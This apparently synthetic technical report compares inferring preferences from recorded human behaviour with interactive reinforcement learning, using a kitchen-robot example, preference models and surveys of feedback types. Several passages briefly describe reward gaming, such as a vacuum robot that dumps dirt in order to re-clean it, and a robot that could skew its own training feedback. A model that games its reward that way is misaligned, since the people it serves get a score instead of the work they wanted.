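# Learning from human behaviour and learning with human participation in interactive reinforcement learning

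## What it means to learn from people's behaviour or with their participation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. A video game comes with a score, but most tasks people want a machine to do don't, because success depends only on what some person wants. The system therefore has to learn what that person wants. One way is for it to observe people's behaviour and infer their goals. Another is for people to watch the system as it trains and correct it, which is called interactive reinforcement learning.

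### A robot that tidies a kitchen

A household robot might have to learn how its owner wants the kitchen left at night. The *state* is whatever is relevant to the robot's next move, including where the pans and knives are, whether the dishwasher is full, and what the robot is holding. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as opening a cupboard or leaving the chopping board alone. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the policy the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. The sequence of states and actions over a whole evening is a *trajectory*.

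The *reward function* scores outcomes or actions, which defines the robot's goal. The owner might try giving one point for every object off the counter by ten o'clock. Training then searches for the policy with the highest total over the evening, which may not start with the move that looks best at first. For example, putting the big pan away first may earn a point immediately but block the shelf that five smaller pans need.

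It is easy to make mistakes when writing such a function by hand. A robot that earns one point for each object it clears away will score well by shutting the kettle in a cupboard every night and throwing out the sourdough starter. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot cleaning a table. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to define "clean" in those terms.

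A *reward model* is a reward function that the system learns from human data, so nobody has to write it by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment sets the reward.

### The same kitchen, learned in two ways

Suppose first that a camera above the sink records the owner tidying through January and February. The owner only wants to finish and go to bed, and isn't trying to teach the robot. The robot's data are the states the owner passed through and the actions the owner took, all recorded before the robot's first attempt. The robot can copy the actions directly, which is imitation learning, or infer a reward function that would make them sensible, which is inverse reinforcement learning. Inferring a reward lets the robot pursue it in its own way. For example, if the goal is to get dry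 pans near the hob, a robot with a longer reach than its owner needn't copy the owner's movements.

The recordings don't show what to do in situations the owner never gets into, such as when a robot arm has wedged a colander behind the pipes. They also contain no explanations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is an inefficient way to teach the robot to make coffee. A person who meant to teach would explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what a button does or try making a cup under guidance, even if the coffee turned out undrinkable. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for any of this, because it assumes that the person is simply doing the task well.

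Suppose instead that the owner watches the robot's attempts from the first evening. On Tuesday it stacks wet pans in the cupboard. The owner moves one to the rack, and this correction changes what the robot learns before Wednesday. The owner might also push the arm aside, say "no", or take over the controls for a minute and hand them back, which is an *intervention*. Surveys classify these forms of input in several competing ways. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) describes the general arrangement as an automated service, a user interface and a learning component, with a person repeatedly giving feedback to the learning component.

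Christiano and colleagues built a version in which the person only compares clips of behaviour. Three processes run at the same time. The current policy produces trajectories and trains on the reward model's scores. A person sees pairs of clips from those trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare. The reward model is fitted to all the comparisons so far. The person never has to demonstrate anything, which matters for tasks that people can't perform but can recognise when done well. The reward model saves human time, since a person can't score every moment of a training run that lasts hundreds or thousands of hours.

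When the owner watches the robot, the data include the robot's own mistakes, even ones no human would make. But they cover only what the robot happens to try while the owner is paying attention.

The two set-ups are easier to tell apart by when the input arrives than by what form it takes. *Offline feedback* is complete before training starts and then stays fixed. *Online feedback* arrives during training and concerns what the current policy does. Suppose an owner spends a Sunday comparing video clips, and the robot then trains alone for a month. The owner has given deliberate judgements, but like the camera footage, they contain no information about the robot's later habits.

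### One model of choice for both

Both approaches need some account of how what a person wants turns into what the person does. Nearly all of them use the same one. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the value to the person of two options, meaning the total reward each would bring. The probability that the person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b\,(V_A - V_B)\right)}$$

where $b$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Say a pan on its hook is worth one unit more to the owner than a pan in the cupboard. At $b=1$ the owner hangs it up 73% of the time, and at $b=3$, 95%. At $b=0$ it's a coin toss, and as $b$ grows without limit the owner never slips.

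Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. In its original form, each item has a positive strength $p$, and A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Substituting $p = \exp(bV)$ and dividing top and bottom by $p_A$ gives the formula above. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. With more than two options, the chance of picking one is its $\exp(bV)$ divided by the sum of $\exp(bV)$ over all the options. Researchers call this form the Boltzmann model.

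The robot learns by using the formula in reverse, inferring preferences from choices. If it starts with even odds that the owner prefers the hook by one unit or the cupboard by one unit, then at $b=1$, seeing the owner choose the hook one evening raises its confidence in the hook hypothesis to 73%. Three such evenings in a row raise it to 95%, but only to 65% if the robot assumes a careless owner, with $b=0.2$. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on the assumed reliability as well as the evidence. Choices alone can't determine $b$, because $b$ and the units of $V$ enter the formula only as a product. When the reward model is a neural network, researchers usually adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

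The formula applies whether or not anyone asked the person a question. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many kinds of human behaviour fit it once the designer specifies which options the person was choosing among and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. For a comparison, the options are the two clips. For a recorded evening, they are all the ways the owner could have tidied. When the owner presses the off switch, the other option was to let the robot carry on. Pressing the switch corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot freezes, so the robot can conclude that freezing was better than what it was about to do. Even a room with nobody in it can provide some evidence. If a carpet and a paved path lead to the same place and the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding the carpet.

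The unlisted options are a guess, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, and a wrong guess makes the inference unreliable. If another pan was already on the hook, the owner's use of the cupboard is no evidence of how they feel about hooks.

The formula also treats error crudely. It makes slips extremely rare as the difference in value grows, whereas real people press the wrong button at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) accordingly treats the model as describing a noisy labeller. Such noise averages out over many choices, but the formula has no term for consistent errors, such as those of an owner who errs in the same direction every night.

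### What the owner does and what the owner intends

*Intent* is what a person wants the system to do now, whether or not their past behaviour shows it. The *inferred preference* is the system's current estimate of what the person wants. Looking at other targets a designer might choose helps show how far the two can differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets, which *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) later listed in a table with their weaknesses. The kitchen cases below are illustrations.

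| Target | The robot does what... | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the owner tells it to do | On "clear the counter", it removes the kettle too |
| Expressed intentions | the owner means it to do | It removes the dishes and leaves the kettle |
| Revealed preferences | the owner's behaviour suggests they prefer | It leaves pans in the sink, as the owner does most nights |
| Informed preferences | the owner would want if rational and informed | It keeps the raw-meat board apart, though the owner has never thought about it |
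| Interests | is objectively best for the owner | It puts the biscuits on the top shelf |
| Values | it morally ought to do, by the individual's or society's lights | It refuses to bin a flatmate's food |

Learning from behaviour aims at revealed preferences, at least to begin with. Gabriel sees advantages in this, since the data are available and a system can respond in real time without waiting for orders. His practical objections are that many different reward functions fit any given behaviour, and that behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, so two months of watching an owner tidy would not show a robot what the owner wants done about a gas leak. He adds that people choose things that harm them, and that preferences adapt to circumstance. An owner whose dishwasher broke years ago may have stopped minding the pile in the sink, and a robot that learns to preserve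 the pile has learned the owner's resignation as well as their preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, and gives the example of a person who clicks on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

Intent can be misinformed or malicious, which is part of why Gabriel favours values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats all preferences as proxies, which people construct from their values, norms and reasons. People are also bad at saying what they intend. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "Write me a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. An owner asked to specify a tidy kitchen in full would also leave things out. That is one reason to let people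 react to attempts instead of having them write everything down beforehand.

### Feedback on purpose and feedback by the way

*Implicit feedback* is what a system reads off actions that a person did for some other purpose. *Explicit feedback* is what a person gives in order to teach or judge the system. Boukhelifa and colleagues trace the distinction to research on search engines, where a user who opens a document is pursuing their own task and may not know that the engine treats the click as a judgement of relevance. This cuts across the question of timing. Shoving the robot out of the way to reach the fridge is implicit feedback in the middle of training, while a demonstration filmed in advance for the robot's benefit is explicit and offline. (The "implicit" in the title of Jeon and colleagues' paper is something else again: it refers to options that nobody wrote down.)

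The same action can mean different things depending on whether a robot is learning from a person's behaviour or with their participation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot will then make 90 of one item or 50 of both. Say the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that watches this learns only that paperclips are worth more than staples. If it began with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, it now expects a paperclip to be worth about 0.75, so it makes 90 of them, for a true value of 46.8. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that they value the two items about equally and made 50 of both, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.04 on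 their own items, but the robot's would have been worth 3.2 more.

A robot therefore has to assume either that its owner is teaching or that they aren't, and it can be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human? (2019)* proves that a robot does better when it takes a teacher's actions at face value than when it interprets ordinary actions as teaching.

### Lag, bias and hardening

In March the owner takes up baking and wants the big board left out overnight, but the robot puts it away because it was trained on the owner's behaviour in January and February. A few more weeks of watching would fix this. The owner also throws the knives into a drawer at the end of every long day while wishing they were in the knife block. In this case, more watching only makes the robot more confident that the owner wants the knives in the drawer.

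Both are gaps between inferred preference and intent, but they behave differently as data accumulate. Write $\theta_t$ for what the owner wants at time $t$, $\hat\theta_t$ for the robot's estimate, and $\theta^{\infty}_t$ for the estimate the same method would reach if it could observe the owner, as they are now, without limit. Then

$$\theta_t-\hat\theta_t \;=\; \underbrace{(\theta^{\infty}_t-\hat\theta_t)}_{\text{lag}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\theta_t-\theta^{\infty}_t)}_{\text{bias}}$$

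*Lag* is the part of the gap that further observation would close. *Bias* is the part that remains however much behaviour the system observes, because its model of the person is wrong. Lag has several causes, and the most obvious is that people change. Much of the basic theory leaves this out. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formal game, the parameters of the human's reward are static, and Shen and colleagues complain that alignment research in general tends to treat its target as fixed.

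Paul Christiano's essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem gives the best argument that bias is a separate problem. He supposes that the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. There is nothing left to observe, so lag is zero. To work out what the person wants, the system must still decide which entries in the table are mistakes. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't help, because a perfect predictor predicts the mistakes too. Christiano grants that a simple error model has been good enough in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally. That may well include putting pans away, but probably not designing a city, which is one of his examples.

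Participation doesn't remove bias. The robot interprets the owner's corrections and comparisons using the same choice model, and an owner who judges by how the counter looks will approve of a robot that crams everything into the nearest cupboard.

*Hardening* means that a flawed behaviour becomes harder to correct as training continues, measured by the human input or further training needed. Suppose a robot starts cramming things into one cupboard in week one, when two or three corrections would stop it. By week ten, it may have arranged its whole routine around that cupboard and almost stopped trying the others. The behaviour has hardened if it now takes forty corrections to stop, but has only persisted if three are still enough. Only experiments can show whether correction really does become harder.

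### Where the two camps part

Few researchers would throw away either source of information. Jeon and colleagues want robots that read what people leak and also learn from what people tell them on purpose. The dispute is over which to trust when they conflict, and over where to spend a person's limited time. It comes down to questions like these:

- Is conduct that nobody staged for the machine a better guide to what people want than the answers and corrections they give while watching it?
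- How much of the gap between inferred preference and intent is lag, which cheap observation can close, and how much is bias?
- When a person's behaviour changes, has their intent changed with it, and should the system follow?
- Does an hour of correction early in training achieve more than the same hour later on, or can a system learn from recordings first and let people fix what is left?

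## How surveys classify the ways people take part

The two kitchens, one where a camera films the owner and one where the owner corrects the robot, differ in when the owner's input arrives and what it responds to. Researchers who survey this field have mostly classified it in other ways, such as by which part of the algorithm the input changes or what form the input takes. None of the six works described here uses the distinction between learning from behaviour and learning with participation as its main division, though two use a similar test to decide what to exclude.

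### By the part of the algorithm that changes

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, wrote for people who design interfaces and need to know where a user can reach into a learning algorithm. They drew on work in robotics, games and human-computer interaction, and identified four main places:

- **The reward function.** The user adds points to those the environment already gives, or supplies all of them.
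- **The policy.** The user says which action to take, and this directly changes the rule for choosing actions.
- **Exploration.** The user steers the robot towards some untried actions and away from others.
- **The value function.** This is the robot's estimate of how much reward it will collect from each state onwards. The algorithm combines it with a second estimate built from human input.

Suppose the owner says "no" as the robot carries a wet pan towards the cupboard. An engineer can turn that into a lost point, make the action less likely, or remove it from the actions the robot may try in that situation. The owner does the same thing in each case, so the scheme classifies the engineer's decision more than the owner's participation. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi put critiques that rule out actions under exploration in their text, but their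 table has a critique-based method for playing Pac-Man under policy.

The survey has no separate category for camera footage. It classifies imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning as ways of giving *action advice*, alongside telling the robot what to do on the spot. Its table lists demonstrations twice, under exploration and under the value function. This scheme assumes an expert who is showing how to do the task, and it has no category for someone like the owner in January, who only wanted to go to bed.

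The same table also records who takes the initiative. An *active* system asks for input, and a *passive* one waits for it. Christiano and colleagues' clip comparisons count as active because the system picks the pairs and shows them to the person. The footage counts as passive, but so does the owner's unrequested correction of the wet pan, so initiative doesn't distinguish the two kitchens either.

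### By what the person does

Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, list similar entry points (reward, value, policy and the final choice of action), but they start from the person's side. Other researchers had used "advice" for everything from explanations to demonstrations, so they first define it as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate "without executing the task". This definition excludes the footage, in which the owner only executes the task.

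They then divide advice by how much it depends on the situation. *General advice*, such as "never put a wet pan away", makes sense on its own, so people can give it before training starts. *Contextual advice*, such as "not there", makes sense only if the robot can tell which moment it refers to. It is called *guidance* when it concerns what to do next and *feedback* when it concerns what the robot has just done. Feedback rates the action, and corrective feedback also supplies the right one.

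The wet pan doesn't fit this definition neatly. By putting the pan on the rack, the owner did a small piece of the task, so strictly it shouldn't count as advice. Najar and Chetouani still include corrective demonstrations among the kinds of corrective feedback. If the owner had said "on the rack" instead, the robot could have learned the same thing, and the instruction would have fit the definition.

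*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and describes each piece of feedback along nine dimensions. A household robot is one of its running examples, so the kitchen example fits the scheme easily. The placements below are illustrations.

| Dimension | Possible values | Footage of the owner | Moving the wet pan |
|---|---|---|---|
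| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | None | Instruct |
| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Implicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Proactive or in reply to a query | Proactive | Proactive |
| Target relation | Absolute or relative | Absolute | Relative to what the robot did |
| Content level | Instance, feature or context | Instance | Instance |
| Target actuality | Observed or hypothetical | Hypothetical | Observed |
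| Temporal granularity | Step, segment, episode or overall behaviour | Episode | Step |
| Choice set size | Binary, discrete or infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Exclusivity | Only source or one of several | Only source | Usually one of several |

*Target actuality* comes closest to the split between behaviour and participation. Feedback has an observed target when it concerns something the robot did, so the examples come from the robot's own policy, whereas those in the footage come from the owner's.

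However, none of the nine dimensions covers when the feedback arrives. A judgement made a month later about a clip from the robot's first day still has an observed target, even if the robot now behaves completely differently. If the robot gets stuck halfway through training and the owner shows it how to descale the kettle, that demonstration has a hypothetical target, even though the owner is standing next to the robot and responding to its difficulty.

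The two ways of learning also differ on the engagement dimension. Metz and colleagues observe that when people can give feedback whenever they like, a system can interpret their silence as agreement. If an owner watches the robot stack the plates and does nothing, that is evidence of agreement, provided they were really watching. The footage from January offers no such evidence, because the robot wasn't doing anything then that the owner could have objected to.

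They classify expression as explicit or implicit by whether the person gives feedback deliberately, but they also count a spoken "I was not satisfied with the behavior" as implicit, because a model has to infer a score from it. As this report has used the terms so far, a remark an owner makes to judge the robot is explicit, whatever processing it needs.

### By the stage of the project

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, classify human participation by when it happens in the project as a whole. In *agent development*, specialists choose the states, actions and reward function. In *agent learning*, people supply ratings, advice, preferences and demonstrations. In *agent evaluation*, experts in the task test the result and decide whether it is ready. In *agent deployment*, users use the agent, and developers decide whether it should go on learning.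 The survey focuses mainly on which explanations people need at each stage. It also argues that all reinforcement learning involves people, even when the agent ends up working alone.

Footage and live corrections both fall in the learning phase, so these phases don't distinguish the two kitchens. But the scheme shows a kind of participation that is easy to miss, because evaluation can send a project back to an earlier phase. Suppose a robot learns only from the footage, the owner watches a trial run, and the engineer then changes the reward to favour the drying rack. A person has seen what the system does and changed what it learns next, though this took three weeks instead of three seconds. On that view, a project that looks like pure learning from recordings may contain a few slow rounds of participation that would not appear in its description of the training data.

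*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is stricter about timing, covering only methods in which people give feedback interactively and online. It therefore leaves out imitation learning, learning from demonstration and pure inverse reinforcement learning. It also requires that the system learn a reward model, that human feedback be the only source of information about the goal, and that the system be able to continue without waiting for the person.

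The survey then scores thirteen earlier surveys on the same four criteria. One of them, on inverse reinforcement learning, satisfies every criterion except the one about interactive, online feedback. On these criteria, inferring a reward from film of the owner differs from learning it from the owner's reactions during training only in whether the feedback is interactive and online. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to separating behaviour from participation. But the survey uses the criterion to decide which work to cover, not to classify the work it covers. Inverse reinforcement learning also meets the criterion once people start to improve the inferred reward interactively. The rule about waiting, meanwhile, excludes some learning with live participation, such as a robot that stops after every pan until its owner approves.

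### When the robot must influence the person

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary by who influences whom. The paper came out of three workshops at a conference on human-robot interaction and is presented as a vision for the field, not a survey. For fuller coverage it refers readers to other work, including a 2022 survey by Celemin and colleagues of interactive imitation learning in robotics. In that kind of learning, people correct a robot while it tries to copy them, so not all imitation is learning from recordings.

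Baraka and colleagues set four minimum conditions for interactive robot learning:

1. At least one robot interacts with at least one person.
2. The robot learns through or because of the interaction, so that its performance on a task improves over time.
3. The person acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour.
4. The robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the person's input.

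The footage satisfies the third condition, since what the owner did in January shapes what the robot does in March. It fails the fourth because the robot had done nothing in January for the owner to respond to, and the owner would have hung up the same pans however well the robot later learned. In the live kitchen, by contrast, the owner reached for the pan because the robot had just put it in the wrong place.

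This changes the kind of data the robot gets. Once the robot stops putting wet pans away, the owner no longer has to correct that and can attend to the next fault. The input follows the robot's current weaknesses, and nobody has to predict them. The robot can also distort its own evidence, for instance by confusing the owner or wearing out their patience. Baraka and colleagues criticize current algorithms for often treating teachers as fixed and reliable sources, when real teachers get tired and change how they teach.

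They use an example to show that a person can be present with a learning algorithm without taking part in the learning. A robot might use a sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether someone sounds pleased, while it talks to people. Those people take part in the learning if the robot trains the classifier during the conversation, using what they say in response to its actions, but not if it only runs the classifier.

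The four conditions do not require the person to intend to teach, and Baraka and colleagues explicitly allow for unintentional teachers. The robot does not have to make a mistake first, either. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot asks for a demonstration when it encounters a new tool. A recording of that demonstration could look much like the footage from January, but the demonstration is interactive because the robot's limitations determined what the owner showed it.

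The second condition is the weak point of the definition because it requires success. If an owner's careless corrections made a robot worse every week, the owner and robot would be interacting and influencing each other, but on a strict reading this wouldn't be interactive robot learning. Anyone assessing the approach needs to study such failures. Baraka and colleagues probably didn't mean to exclude them, since they discuss contradictory and even dangerous teaching at length.

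### The warning about pre-collected data

Baraka and colleagues also wrote the paper to "sound an alarm". They think the search for a general-purpose robot is pushing interactive learning aside. That search relies on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad datasets and then adapted to particular tasks. In the approach they criticise, people provide demonstrations and the robot then learns in isolation.

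They give three reasons to doubt that more data will be enough. The first is quantity. Language models train on trillions of samples, and a robot recording 30 samples a second would take over a thousand years to approach that number. The second is quality, since people make errors and contradict themselves, and the hidden human labour that cleans up a dataset can't keep pace with a live interaction. The third is computing power, because a robot that learns on the spot can't always rely on a connection to a data centre.

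The argument from quantity is weaker than it sounds, because a thousand robots running around the clock at 30 samples a second would collect a trillion samples in about a year. Baraka and colleagues concede that a large enough population of robots might collect that much data, but argue that the first robots will have to learn without it. The points about quality and computing power explain why current methods favour recordings, but they are also difficulties for interactive learning. The paper has no count of studies or funding to show that one kind of work is displacing the other, so the alarm is based on the judgement of people who work in the field.

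Baraka and colleagues say that datasets of interactions are of limited use for training, although they help other researchers check results. This follows because the robot influences the person, so each recorded correction responds to something a particular robot did. When a new robot has different faults, the dataset won't include corrections for its mistakes, only for the earlier robot's. If that is right, no number of recordings can fully replace having a person there.

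### Cases that fit neither approach cleanly

The surveys classify participation by at least four things that can vary separately: when the input arrives, whether the person knows they are teaching, who takes the initiative, and whether the person and the agent influence each other. The split between behaviour and participation does not correspond to any single one of them. The two kitchens look like opposites because they differ in three of the four.

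It helps to write participation as a loop. Let $\theta_t$ be what the owner wants at time $t$, as before, let $\pi_t$ be the robot's policy and let $h_t$ be the owner's input. Then

$$h_t \sim P(h \mid \theta_t, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = U(\pi_t, h_t)$$

where $U$ is whatever update the training algorithm makes. The first expression means that the owner's input depends partly on what the robot currently does. The second means that the input changes what the robot does next. With the footage, $\pi_t$ drops out of the first expression. Mixed cases weaken or delay one of these links, or keep both while changing something else that people associate with participation.

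**Comparisons that people make once.** The owner who spent a Sunday judging clips was teaching deliberately, but the judgments applied only to the policy as it was that day. Under Metz and colleagues' dimensions, this is close to live correction, but the rule about online feedback excludes it. Najar and Chetouani describe a similar arrangement, where a teacher gives contextual advice on recordings of the robot's earlier attempts. Baraka and colleagues see parallels between their field and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but say that reinforcement learning from human feedback lacks real-time interaction.

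According to Baraka and colleagues, when a driver overrules a current self-driving system, the car doesn't learn from the correction immediately. Developers collect the corrections and train on them later. The driver is responding to what the car does now, but the response changes the car's behaviour only after a delay. If the developers retrain the system every month and return it to the same drivers, the drivers are participating at a monthly pace. If they do this only once, the process is closer to the Sunday comparisons.

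Metz and colleagues mention a person who cleans something again after the robot has finished, with no clear intention to teach it. An owner who rewashes a greasy pan is acting for their own purposes, which is typical of learning from behaviour. Yet the robot's work prompted the rewashing, and if the robot learns from it overnight, each has influenced the other. Baraka and colleagues imagine a car that similarly learns from a driver's gaze. If the driver regularly looks at pedestrians before braking, the car learns to prepare to slow down when the driver looks at them.

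A robot's owner might write a rule such as "never put a wet pan away" before training begins. The owner is teaching on purpose but hasn't seen the robot do anything, and the robot isn't inferring a preference from the owner's conduct. This case fits Najar and Chetouani's category of general advice well, but it is hard to place in the split between learning from human behaviour and learning with human participation.

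These cases affect how far a result about one kind of participation applies to another. An experiment that compares fresh judgements with old ones tests whether input should depend on the current policy, but not whether the person has to be teaching deliberately, because both sets of judgements are deliberate. An experiment that compares film of an owner with live corrections changes the timing, the person's awareness and the direction of influence at once, so it can't show which change made the difference.

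| Work | What it sorts by | Learning from behaviour: the footage | Learning with participation: the live kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | Part of the algorithm that changes, and who takes the initiative | Action advice, passive | Any of the four parts, active if the robot asks |
| Najar and Chetouani | Form of advice, and where it enters the algorithm | Out of scope | Contextual advice |
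| Metz and colleagues | Nine dimensions of feedback | No intent to teach, hypothetical target | Usually intentional, observed target |
| Retzlaff and colleagues | Phase of the project | Learning | Learning, and sometimes evaluation or deployment |
| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Four rules for what to include | Out of scope | In scope if it trains a reward model and the robot needn't wait |
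| Baraka and colleagues | Four conditions for interactive robot learning | Fails, because the robot doesn't influence the person | Meets all four if the robot improves |

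## The case for inferring preferences from behaviour

The case for learning from behaviour starts with people's time, which limits how much data a system can have. Filming an owner as they tidy the kitchen takes none of their time, because they would have tidied it anyway, whereas correcting a household robot takes up an evening. Researchers can record millions of journeys that people make for their own reasons, but they couldn't ask millions of travellers to compare routes.

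Behaviour also reveals preferences that nobody thought to ask about. Someone writing a questionnaire about routes will probably ask about time and tolls and may forget left turns, but drivers who dislike left turns avoid them anyway. A reward function inferred from behaviour can also predict choices in situations that haven't come up yet. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data couldn't show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred Danes' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most people better off, raised more revenue and cut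 carbon dioxide emissions. These results are a model's forecast, though people surveyed about an unfamiliar tax would also have had to predict their own behaviour.

The boldest claim is that what people do reveals their preferences more accurately than what they say. Someone may say in a survey that they love the scenic route and still take the ring road every morning. What people say also depends on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. However, choices can be as easy to sway as answers. In an experiment they also cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods.

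### From observed actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem to machine learning in this form. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally and worked out which reward functions would make the person's behaviour optimal.

Call the person's usual action in each state $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, let $R$ be the list of rewards for the states, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The person's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

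$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they keep acting as they do now. The inequality means that switching to a different action for one step, in any state, wouldn't increase that expected reward.

Suppose the owner always hangs the pan on its hook instead of putting it in the cupboard. The condition then requires only that a hung pan is worth at least as much as one in the cupboard. Values of 1 for the hook and 0 for the cupboard satisfy it, but so do 100 and 99, and so do 0 and 0, which would mean the owner doesn't care. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. To choose among the candidates, they looked for the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They capped the size of the rewards, since otherwise the margin could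 grow without limit, and added a penalty that favours rewarding few states. If values must lie between 0 and 1, their method assigns 1 to the hook and 0 to the cupboard. The margin and the penalty are rules of thumb, and the footage provides no evidence for them.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's true reward. They described behaviour by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and looked for a policy with the same average amount of each feature as the expert. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, matching the averages gives the same total reward whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of policies match the same averages, and the method had no principled way to choose among them.

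### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by choosing the most evenly spread distribution over routes that still matches the averages. That distribution favours some routes over others only as far as the data require. It turns out to be the Boltzmann model applied to whole routes. If $f_\zeta$ lists the features of route $\zeta$ and $w$ lists their weights,

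$$P(\zeta \mid w)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible routes. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, predicts how often drivers will take each route, compares the predicted features with the observed ones, and adjusts each weight in the direction of the difference.

Suppose drivers can take a route with one left turn or a route with four, and 80% take the route with one, so they make 1.6 left turns on average. If the weight on left turns is zero, the model gives the routes equal probability and predicts an average of 2.5. The algorithm lowers the weight until the prediction falls to 1.6, which happens at about −0.46 units per left turn.

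Comparing whole routes avoids an odd result of earlier methods, which applied the same kind of formula separately at each junction. If a driver has three equally good routes and two of them share their first stretch of road, a junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the model described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. The model predicted the route of each trip from its start and end points.

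| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction by junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement came from learning preferences, since even the junction-by-junction model predicted routes much better than assuming that drivers took the fastest one. Maximum entropy matched another 1.5 percentage points of the distance driven. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, also predicted drivers' next turns and, during a trip, their destinations. Such a system could warn drivers about traffic ahead without asking where they were going.

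*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports that maximum entropy methods became the most widely used kind of inverse reinforcement learning, but it returns to Ng and Russell's formulation for cases where researchers need fast and reproducible answers. Economists had separately reached the same formula as the maximum entropy methods, in models of how people make a series of choices over time. Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields explain the formula differently. In the economic models, people always choose their best option, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they see. For example, someone who leaves a pan out one night may be planning to make an omelette at six in the morning, which the observer doesn't know.

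### Keeping several explanations open

All these methods return a single answer, even when the evidence supports several. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability for every possible reward function instead. With $O$ for the observed actions,

$$P(R\mid O)\;\propto\; P(R)\,P(O\mid R)$$

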